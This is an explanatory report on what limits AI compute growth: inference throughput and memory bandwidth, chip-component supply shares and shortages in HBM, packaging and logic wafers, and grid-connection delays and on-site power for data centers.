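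Model size also affects the total, because the same chips would produce fewer tokens from a larger model. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token. The estimate also assigns every chip to inference, although developers need many of them for training and experiments. Epoch AI required at least 35 tokens a second for each user, and a stricter standard would force operators to use smaller batches. The three corrections for real hardware lowered the world total for short requests only from 36 billion to 20 billion, so they matter less than the length of requests.

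### Using more of one resource to save another

Speculative decoding uses spare computing capacity to save bandwidth. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. Each correct prediction saves one read of the weights from memory, while the calculations on wrong predictions are wasted. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple decoding speed at a given batch size. Prefill doesn't benefit, so total output rises only 1.6 to 2 times. The technique helps only while bandwidth is the limit, and it brings the computing limit closer because it adds calculations for each user.

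Compressing the cache involves a similar trade-off. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a short combined record for each token instead of its full keys and values. The chip has less to store and read, but attention during decode takes three to four times as many calculations. An operator limited by computing power rather than bandwidth would gain little speed, though the smaller cache would still leave memory for more users.

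Operators can also reduce computation by storing more caches. Once high-bandwidth memory is full, a system has to discard old caches and must reprocess the whole conversation if the user returns. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on a server with eight B300 chips, running 512 coding sessions at a time for eight hours in each setup. Nexithon Technologies reports that with high-bandwidth memory alone, 60 percent of the prefill work repeated earlier work. When the server could also keep caches on shared flash drives, it produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour. The share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44 to 97 percent.

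WEKA had an obvious interest in that result, and a test of one model on one server can't show how large the gain would be elsewhere. But the mechanism is plausible, so an operator who sees busy chips and slow answers might mistake a shortage of memory capacity for a shortage of processors, and buy more chips when cheap storage would have helped more.

Another option is to run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Tests of TaiChi, a serving system that Nexithon Technologies also describes, found that separation works better when users need a steady flow of text, while running both stages on the same chips works better when they need the first word quickly. Neither approach is best when both needs matter about equally. TaiChi combines the two approaches and completed up to 40 percent more requests than the best alternatives within the time limits for both the first word and the text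 that follows.

### Does bandwidth always lag behind computation?

The history of single chips supports the belief that memory bandwidth limits AI growth. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that calculation speed per chip doubled every 2.3 years (about 35 percent growth a year), while memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years (about 18 percent a year). Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

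More recent totals, by contrast, show bandwidth growing faster than computation. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI put growth in total bandwidth at 4.1 times a year and in total computation at 3.4 times. The number of chips affects both totals equally, so the average chip's bandwidth per unit of computation rose about 21 percent a year.

One likely reason is the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of shipments in that chip family rose from about 5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025. This split is uncertain because Nvidia reports the two chips together. When Epoch AI varied its assumptions about other chips' specifications, bandwidth growth stayed between 4.0 and 4.5 times a year.

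Bandwidth has grown faster than computation, but that trend could easily reverse. A GB300 rack does 50 percent more four-bit calculations than a GB200 rack and holds 54 percent more memory, but has the same bandwidth. The trend also depends on the unit used, because Epoch AI measures computing capacity in eight-bit operations, while its Kimi calculation mostly uses four-bit numbers. Newer chips can calculate in four-bit numbers but the H100 can't, so a four-bit count would show faster growth in computation than an eight-bit count and might remove bandwidth's lead.

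### The Inference Performance Index

Neither total measures how much inference the chips can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index models how much work each chip can do on a fixed set of agentic tasks and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. According to Nexithon Technologies, one GB300 equals about 25 H100s on the index, although it does only 2.5 times as many eight-bit calculations as an H100.

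Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up 500 gigabytes, is an example of how such a large difference can arise. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for caches. A GB300 rack has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 per chip. Each GB300 has only 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but 16 times as much room for caches, because one copy of the weights is spread across 72 chips instead of 8 chips. Each GB300 can therefore hold 16 times as many conversations of the same length, and each fetch of the weights serves a much larger batch.

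Li's index directly measures the benefit of grouping more chips. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores 1.9 times as high as a B300 in an eight-chip server, though Nexithon Technologies notes that both have the same type of processor.

The index comes from a model, so it needs checking against real systems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at set speeds. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200, a 41-fold difference. The 20x in the title is probably per unit of power, since Artificial Analysis's main measure is agents per megawatt.

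The test supports the view that inference can improve far more than calculation speed. It doesn't confirm the figure of 25, which refers to a different older chip and workload. NVIDIA reports per-megawatt gains over the H200 ranging from up to 15 times to up to 80 times, depending on the model.

### Why the growth rates differ

Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic inference had grown much faster than computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's May forecast that inference capacity would grow 3.4 times a year for short and long requests alike.

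| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | 3.3 times | Since 2022 |
| Total computing capacity | 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Total computing capacity | 2.6 times | One year, reported November 2026 |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6 times | One year, reported November 2026 |

The growth rates for computing are consistent when total capacity is separated from new sales. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that new sales grew by a factor of about 6 in 2023 and 2.5 a year since. The long-run average of 3.3 is higher than the recent rate because it includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025, so companies added two units for every unit in place at the start of that year. If they added 2.5 times as much in 2026, or five units, the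 total would rise from three units to eight, a factor of 2.7, which is close to Li's figure of 2.6.

The gap between 2.6 and 4.6 has a different cause. The index includes the gain from replacing older servers, which the May forecast left out because it assumed that every chip sat in a 72-chip rack. Suppose the world had 100 H100s and 25 GB300s, and a year later had the same H100s and 129 GB300s. If each GB300 were equivalent to 2.5 H100s in calculation speed and 25 H100s in inference, computing capacity would grow 2.6 times and inference capacity 4.6 times. The change in the mix of chips is enough to produce both of Li's figures, even if no chip improved during the year.

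Such a gain shrinks as the older chips become a small part of the total. If computing capacity in the example grew 2.6 times again the next year, with only GB300s added, inference capacity would grow only about 3 times. The gap between the two growth rates would stay as wide as it was in 2026 only if Vera Rubin or a later generation improved inference much more than calculation speed, as the GB300 did.

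## Chips, packaging and memory in supply-chain accounts

An AI chip contains parts that several factories made weeks or months before its sale. TSMC prints processor circuits on logic wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimeters across, and cuts each wafer into dozens of rectangles called dies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory dies. TSMC then sets processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. This step is called advanced packaging, and nearly all high-end AI chips go through TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

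A chip's logic dies, memory and packaging use factory capacity at different times. In its first estimate, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to arrive before packaging starts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a later version, uses a 10-week lag for logic, counted from the day TSMC finishes the wafer, while Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks. With the 10-week lag, a chip sold on April 1 used a wafer finished in late January and packaging capacity from early February. The choice of lag makes little difference to yearly totals, but it can move a lot of demand from one quarter to another.

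### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers or HBM stacks they use, so Epoch AI works backward from revenue. It divides what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon earn or spend on AI chips by estimated prices to get the number of chips, then converts chips into components. For logic wafers, the formula is

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

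The last term is there because a failed package ruins the processor and memory inside it. Epoch AI then divides the result by an estimate of world supply, which it makes differently for each component:

- For logic, it uses TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from wafers made with its 3-nanometer (3 nm) process. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market, so world supply was about 445,000.
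- For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures, because TSMC doesn't disclose its capacity.
- For HBM, it uses sales in dollars, based on Micron's statements that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

The count also has to include unsold chips. In 2025 Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips, which it had designed for China, after new American export restrictions. Epoch AI divides that amount by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. This match is a useful check on the cost figures behind much of the inventory calculation.

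Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each input a low, a likely and a high value, then draws random values from those ranges 10,000 times and recalculates the shares each time. It reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of results. This shows how much the known uncertainties affect the shares, but it can't correct for an input whose true value lies outside its chosen range.

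| Component | Four designers' share in 2025, first estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | Over 90% | About 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | Over 90% | About 87% |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 12% | About 10% |

Other analysts' figures are close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce, a market research firm, put the four designers' combined share of HBM at 95 percent. The largest gap is in Google's packaging, where JP Morgan's figure of 96,000 wafers is almost a fifth higher than Epoch AI's 81,000, possibly because JP Morgan's count includes chips for other companies.

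### High shares and real shortages

A 90 percent share doesn't prove that a component is scarce. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it even if there were a glut. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by sales, which leaves out unsold stacks and idle production lines. Its packaging figure measures capacity, so a share close to 100 percent is better evidence of a shortage there.

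A low AI share of a component's supply doesn't prove that the component is plentiful. Makers of phones, computers and networking chips kept TSMC's advanced logic lines busy throughout 2024 and 2025. The share still matters because it limits how far AI designers can grow by taking supply from other buyers. With 10 percent of logic wafers, they could double their supply by outbidding others for a ninth of the rest, whereas with 90 percent of HBM, they could outbid every other buyer and gain only 11 percent before having to wait for new factories.

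### From packaging to memory

The quarterly estimates show packaging loosening while memory tightened.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. Over the same period, designers moved to chips with much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 for the H200 and 80 for the H100.

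Epoch AI warns that the estimates for two of these quarters are fragile. For the first quarter of 2025, many of the simulation's results put packaging demand above total supply, which can't happen. The HBM figure for the last quarter depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory belongs in that quarter. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than the percentages.

Chinese stockpiling also explains part of the jump in the four designers' share of HBM. American export controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Chinese companies stocked up beforehand. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them around 7 million stacks that month. If most held 16 gigabytes, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that buyers outside the four designers took about $2.65 billion of HBM that quarter and about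 $940 million in the next. The four designers' share rose from 64 to 85 percent even though their own purchases grew by only about $0.7 billion, so much of the early increase came from other buyers buying less. The later increase is better evidence of a shortage, because it continued while the whole HBM market grew by more than 70 percent between the first and last quarters of 2025.

Buyers' behavior also suggests that HBM was scarce, since customers rarely offer to finance a supplier's factory if they can get enough of its product. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for the machines to equip them.

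### What the components cost

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
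| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about half of component spending at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Packaging was less than a fifth of component spending in 2024, even though it was probably the bottleneck late that year. These figures cover only the chip, not the servers, networks and buildings around it.

### Three shortages at once in 2026

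By late 2026 the supply chain no longer had one obvious bottleneck. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two most advanced logic processes and its packaging were in short supply in the third quarter. SK hynix described an even larger shortage of memory.

The strongest evidence on packaging comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). When an analyst asked about EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed the competition because TSMC's own packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He added that more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more processor wafers. The statement is fairly credible because a supplier has little reason to exaggerate a shortage and send customers to a rival.

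The packaging shortage may be shrinking, though. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, in techsoda, cites TrendForce figures that show the gap between supply and demand narrowing from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year, as capacity reaches 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. That would be about twice the capacity of a year earlier.

According to the same note, certification rather than capacity now limits memory. Nvidia has to test and approve each supplier's HBM before using it, and in June 2026 it approved three suppliers of HBM4, the newest generation. Certification affects which maker gets the orders. But if all three makers have sold everything they can produce, as Epoch AI found in May, approving more of one maker's product mostly moves a fixed supply between buyers. It would raise the total only if a maker had capacity that it couldn't use without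 approval.

SK hynix gave the longest forecast of the shortage. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company expected memory to stay short through 2030. It had signed long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's earnings call, reports that managers said customers wanted more than twice what SK hynix could supply. Counting orders still under negotiation, its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029.

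The signed agreements are better evidence than the requests because they include deposits, while a customer who expects to get half of an order can ask for twice as much. Wei described this problem on TSMC's July call, saying that every customer gives an honest forecast but "all the truth together is not a truth", because each one plans to win. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, notes that SK hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. A fall in demand could end the shortage well before 2030, even if no new factories were built.

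董 reports that some customers have started replacing 12-layer HBM stacks with 8-layer ones, which SK hynix explained as a way to build more AI chips from a limited supply. A chip with eight 12-layer stacks needs 96 memory dies, and one with eight 8-layer stacks needs 64, so the same number of dies can supply 50 percent more chips. But building 50 percent more chips also takes 50 percent more processors and packaging, which are in short supply too. Each chip also has a third less memory, unless the dies hold more. SK hynix expects denser dies in the next generation to make up for much of the loss.

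### Why logic may tighten next

AI designers could outbid phone makers for logic wafers in 2025 partly because most AI chips used TSMC's older 5 nm process family. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm, where supply is smaller and Apple is already a large customer. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined.

Epoch AI's supply estimates imply that the world produced about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers and 2.4 million 5 nm-family wafers in 2025. The four designers used about 380,000 of these, or 10 percent. If they had made all of their chips at 3 nm, the same number of wafers would have been 27 percent of the 3 nm supply, and doubling their orders would have taken more than half.

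TSMC has responded by continuing to expand its 3 nm capacity. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October call, reports that the company usually stops adding capacity once a process reaches its target. For 3 nm, however, it is building new factories, converting 5 nm machines and moving work between production lines. Converting machines is faster than building factories, but it reduces 5 nm capacity, so it helps less if customers still want 5 nm chips.

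### Why new supply takes years

Money alone doesn't seem to limit memory makers. SK hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani. It also planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, so it could pay for more factories. It may be holding back because it can't build or equip them any faster, or because it fears a glut once they open, but it's hard to tell which from outside.

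Construction is slow. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* estimates that a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start operating. The builders first need a cleanroom, a hall with air filtered to keep dust from ruining the wafers. Then they have to install and tune the production machines, which can also take a long time. For example, TSMC (2026) told investors in January 2026 that the building for its second Arizona factory was complete, but it didn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

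Chipmaking machines can run short. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light and which only ASML makes. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. By October it described equipment supply as tight, according to 张, though it said it had planned ahead with its suppliers.

HBM is also harder to make than ordinary memory. A stack works only if every layer works. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks will work, but at 97 percent only 69 percent will. A wafer also yields fewer bits of HBM, because the dies need room for vertical connections and a much wider data path. Micron has said that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary server memory to produce the same number of bits. Moving a wafer from ordinary memory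 to HBM therefore takes about three bits from phones and computers for each bit it adds to AI.

Longer production times reduce output further. A simulation in SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction: Simulating the Next Wafer Demand Inflection* assumes that demand for DRAM bits grows 15 percent a year and that each wafer spends 14.8 percent longer in production. Factories would then have to start 23.9 percent more wafers each year, and none was doing so. SK hynix managers also said on the October call that adding factories doesn't bring a proportional increase in supply. Many of the extra bits used to come from shrinking the circuits, which they said is becoming harder.

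Micron, SK hynix and TSMC plan to add most of their new capacity in 2027 and 2028. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* gives the dates for Micron, Nam and 董 give those for SK hynix, and 张 gives those for TSMC.

| Company and site | Product | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, M15X | HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix, first Yongin factory | Memory | Production increases during 2027 |
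| Micron, new factories | Memory | 2027–2028 |
| TSMC, Tainan | 3 nm logic | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | 3 nm logic | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, further Tainan factory | 3 nm logic | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto factory | 3 nm logic | 2028 |

TSMC's dates have not been delayed so far. In April Focus Taiwan reported the same schedule for Tainan and Kumamoto, and the Arizona date has since moved slightly earlier. Developing a new process takes far longer than building a factory for an existing one. TSMC puts the time from the start of development to high-volume production at five to seven years.

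Growth rates suggest that memory will stay scarce longer than packaging. Packaging capacity grew by about 70 percent in 2025 and was on course to roughly double in 2026. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by only about 25 percent in 2027, because supply can't support more. HBM output can grow faster for a while if manufacturers convert production lines from other memory, but each bit of HBM gained this way means three fewer bits for phone and computer makers.

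### How many wafers a gigawatt needs

Epoch AI's formula roughly converts between wafers, the unit chip makers plan in, and gigawatts, the unit data center companies plan in. The result is a calculation, not a manufacturer's figure.

Suppose a one-gigawatt facility runs 500,000 B300s, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. Each B300 has two large processor dies, and a wafer holds about 60 of them. If 70 percent of dies and 90 percent of packages work, the facility needs

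1,000,000 ÷ (60 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 26,000 logic wafers

Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies typically work, so the facility would need about 37,000 logic wafers at the low end of that range and 22,000 at the high end. Nvidia used about four packaging wafers for every three logic wafers in 2025, so the facility also needs about 35,000 packaging wafers. Memory requires the most wafers. Eight 12-layer stacks per chip add up to 48 million memory dies. At about 11 by 11 millimeters each, they would fill more than 80,000 DRAM wafers even if every die worked.

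At Nvidia's average proportions, one such gigawatt would have used about 0.7 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, but 5 to 7 percent of both its packaging capacity and its HBM. This is why packaging and memory ran short first.

At the end-2025 rate of 66,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 22 gigawatts' worth of B300s in a year if it packaged nothing else. Later chips will change the conversion from wafers to gigawatts, because larger packages take up more of each wafer but also draw more power. TSMC has begun to check whether its customers will have the electricity to run its chips. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centers, and 张 reports that TSMC was satisfied with what they found.

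## Power in grid and construction records

Developers can build a data center in 18 to 36 months, but the grid work to supply it can take 5 to 10 years. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data centers connect to power systems, concludes that many current delays are on the grid side. A company whose chips are ready this year may therefore have nowhere to run them unless it applied for power years ago.

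### From application to running site

A data center developer first arranges financing, land and a contract for electricity, then applies to the grid operator for a connection. The operator's engineers simulate the network at peak demand with the new site added. They list the lines and substations that would overload and estimate the cost of upgrading them. If the developer accepts the cost rather than withdrawing, the utility orders transformers and builds the upgrades while the developer builds the site. Both test the connection before the operator switches on the power.

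Operators base the study on the worst hour of the year. They take the limit of a line or substation, subtract the capacity already promised to others, and compare the rest with the new site's maximum draw. If a substation can carry 500 megawatts and the operator has promised 420, a 150-megawatt site fails. It fails even if the substation carries less than 350 megawatts in all but a few dozen hours of the year. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that this approach raises upgrade costs and delays access.

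Electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), cites lead times of two to five years for transformers in 2024, up from less than one year in 2020. The lead time for high-voltage circuit breakers was almost three years in late 2023.

New power plants go through a similar but separate queue. American plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to selling power, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Articles about data centers often quote figures like this one, but these figures measure the wait for new power plants, not for data centers.

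### Waits by region

Song and colleagues give lead times from planning to connection for major data center regions:

| Region | Lead time (years) | Operating (megawatts) | Planned (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 | 850 | 250 |
| Tokyo | 10 | 1,200 | 1,705 |
| Frankfurt | 7 | 800 | 1,228 |
| London | 7 | 1,290 | 1,300 |
| Virginia | 7 | 11,300 | 37,500 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
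| Singapore | 4 | 1,000 | 237 |
| Sydney | 3 | 750 | 1,102 |
| Dallas | 2.5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Mumbai | 2 | 750 | 998 |

In Dallas, Mumbai and Sydney, the whole process takes no longer than construction often does, so the grid may add little delay, but in Virginia it adds at least four years. Developers could avoid much of the wait by building elsewhere, but Virginia has 58 percent of the planned capacity in the table, while the three fastest regions have 19 percent. Some of those plans will probably never go ahead.

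Even a short wait is long compared with how fast AI data centers are growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would grow eightfold in the two and a half years that a Dallas project takes.

Some places have stopped taking applications. Song and colleagues list the grid operators of Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands as having paused new ones.

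### Why queues overstate demand

By October 2025, data centers had asked to connect 143.5 gigawatts to ERCOT, the grid that supplies about 90 percent of Texas's electricity. ERCOT's record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026), which gives both figures, describes much of the backlog on American grids as "phantom projects".

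Applying is cheap, and places in the queue have traditionally gone to whoever applies first. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site can therefore apply in five places and accept the first offer. The queues then include 2,500 megawatts of requests, 2,000 of which will never be used. Other developers apply before they have any customers. Longer queues give developers more reason to apply early and in several places, which makes the queues longer.

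Works in Progress reports that developers eventually withdrew 72 percent of the connection requests made since 2000. At that rate, about 40 gigawatts of the Texas requests would remain, almost half of the state's record demand. This estimate is rough because the withdrawal rate seems to be based mainly on requests from power plants.

Withdrawals also slow the projects that remain. If an early project was going to pay for a new line and then drops out, the grid operator may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it. In one extreme case, a repeat study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

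Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits, proof of land or disclosure of duplicate requests. Britain, Germany and Texas have also moved to "first-ready, first-served" rules, which favor projects closest to construction. Works in Progress proposes going further by auctioning places in a fast track, arguing that developers know better than any official whether their project will succeed. An auction would probably clear out weak projects, but it would also favor AI companies over customers with less money. Since January 2026, the Netherlands has instead given priority to uses such as housing, hospitals, schools and defense.

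### Short of electricity or short of connections?

One view is that electricity will limit American AI more than anything else. In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called access to advanced chips a secondary concern, because large cloud companies couldn't power the chips they already had. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that the grid could severely limit the industry's growth. It contrasted this with China, where a visiting analyst found that AI companies considered energy a "solved problem".

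Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for most hours of the year but can't always deliver it where and when data centers need it. Norris and colleagues support this view with their finding that average demand on 22 large American grids was 53 percent of peak demand. Epoch AI also argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think".

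Official forecasts complicate the second view. ERCOT expects to fall short of demand in summer 2028, and in 2025 PJM, the largest American grid, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected needs. NERC, which monitors grid reliability, forecast in 2025 that North America's summer peak would rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, 69 percent more than it had projected a year earlier. These shortages are at peak hours, so they don't contradict the claim that power is plentiful the rest of the time. But fixing them requires more capacity or lower peak use, not only better connections. The demand forecasts may be too high if they include data centers that nobody will build.

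Electricity has clearly not stopped AI's growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2025, though this estimate doesn't measure how much faster the industry would have grown with quicker grid connections. The evidence fits delays in getting power better than a shortage of energy.

### Using less at the peak

Norris and colleagues calculated how much new demand the existing system could serve if the new users cut back at the busiest hours. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 on 22 grids that serve 95 percent of the country's peak load. For each grid, they added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the highest demand recorded for that season, they counted the excess as a cut:

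cut rate = energy cut in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

They then solved for the new load that gave an average cut rate of 0.25 percent, and repeated this for higher rates.

| Cut rate | New load the grids could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |
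| 5% | 215 gigawatts | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Works in Progress and Epoch AI both describe the first row as 22 hours of cuts a year. That is 0.25 percent of 8,760 hours, and it would be right if the new users always shut down completely. In the study, most cuts are partial and are spread over about 85 hours a year. An operator who can only switch a whole site on or off might therefore have to shut down for far more than 22 hours a year.

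Either way, the loss looks small. Opening a month early gives a data center 730 more hours of operation, as many as it would lose in 33 years of such cuts.

The study's main weakness is that it ignores the limits of local transmission lines, which raises its estimate of the load the system could add. Norris and colleagues say their results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of that load. They also left out the reserves that grids hold above their past peaks, which lowers the estimate.

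The regional results also show that flexibility alone can't clear the queues. At a 0.25 percent cut rate, the estimate for Texas is 6.5 gigawatts, less than 5 percent of the data center requests there. The estimate for all of PJM, which includes most of Virginia, is 13.3 gigawatts, while developers plan 37.5 gigawatts in Virginia alone.

Another assumption is that data centers can reduce their power use when asked. Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Europe, Taiwan and several American regions. Song and colleagues describe a newer test in which software reduced the power use of a 130-kilowatt cluster of AI chips on request without disrupting priority jobs. The result is encouraging, but 130 kilowatts is little more than one modern rack uses, and a one-gigawatt site uses thousands of times as much.

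How much a data center loses from a power cut also depends on what its chips are doing. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that electricity used for interruptible work, such as training, is worth less than a tenth as much as electricity used to answer users under a service guarantee. A data center that mostly serves users would therefore lose much more from a cut, unless it could send their requests elsewhere. If inference takes up a growing share of computing, flexibility will become more expensive.

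### Will the rules allow it?

Until recently, a data center that offered to cut its peak use often got nothing in return. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large users appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The decision did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, but it put the operators on a "short leash" (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

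The grid operator PJM had proposed to curtail large users that didn't bring matching new generation. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC turned down most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* notes that FERC approved interruptible service for large users at SPP, another grid operator, so the regulator doesn't object to such service in general.

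Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM tried again in November, proposing to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators' filings focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs. A one-year review would help, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for transformers.

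### Bringing their own power

Burning gas on site has been the fastest way to avoid the queue. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

Other companies now do the same on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis reports that in 2026 Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site generation, including 2.7 gigawatts with Chevron. Google, long reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at an off-grid campus in Armstrong County and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming.

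Building a gas plant would add about 10 percent to the cost of the project, before fuel and spare turbines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the cost of a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster at about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the racks of chips, or $24 billion per gigawatt. Works in Progress gives $2,500 per kilowatt for an efficient gas plant, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt. If chips lose a fifth of their value each year, leaving one gigawatt's $15 billion of chips idle for a year would cost $3 billion, so the plant could pay for itself by avoiding a one-year wait for power.

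Supply is a bigger obstacle than cost. Some estimates in 2025 put the wait for new gas turbines at more than six years, which may be one reason companies are also buying fuel cells and renting portable generators. Large sites also need a gas pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power. Microsoft's contract with Chevron may exceed that amount if all the capacity is for one site.

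Batteries are cheaper, at about $1,300 per kilowatt for four hours of storage, but they only store power. They suit a site that has a grid connection and must stop using it for short periods. They could easily cover the average cut of 1.7 hours in the Duke study, although a long heat wave could bring cuts that drain them. Most data centers also have backup generators that could run at the peak, but air pollution rules often limit their use.

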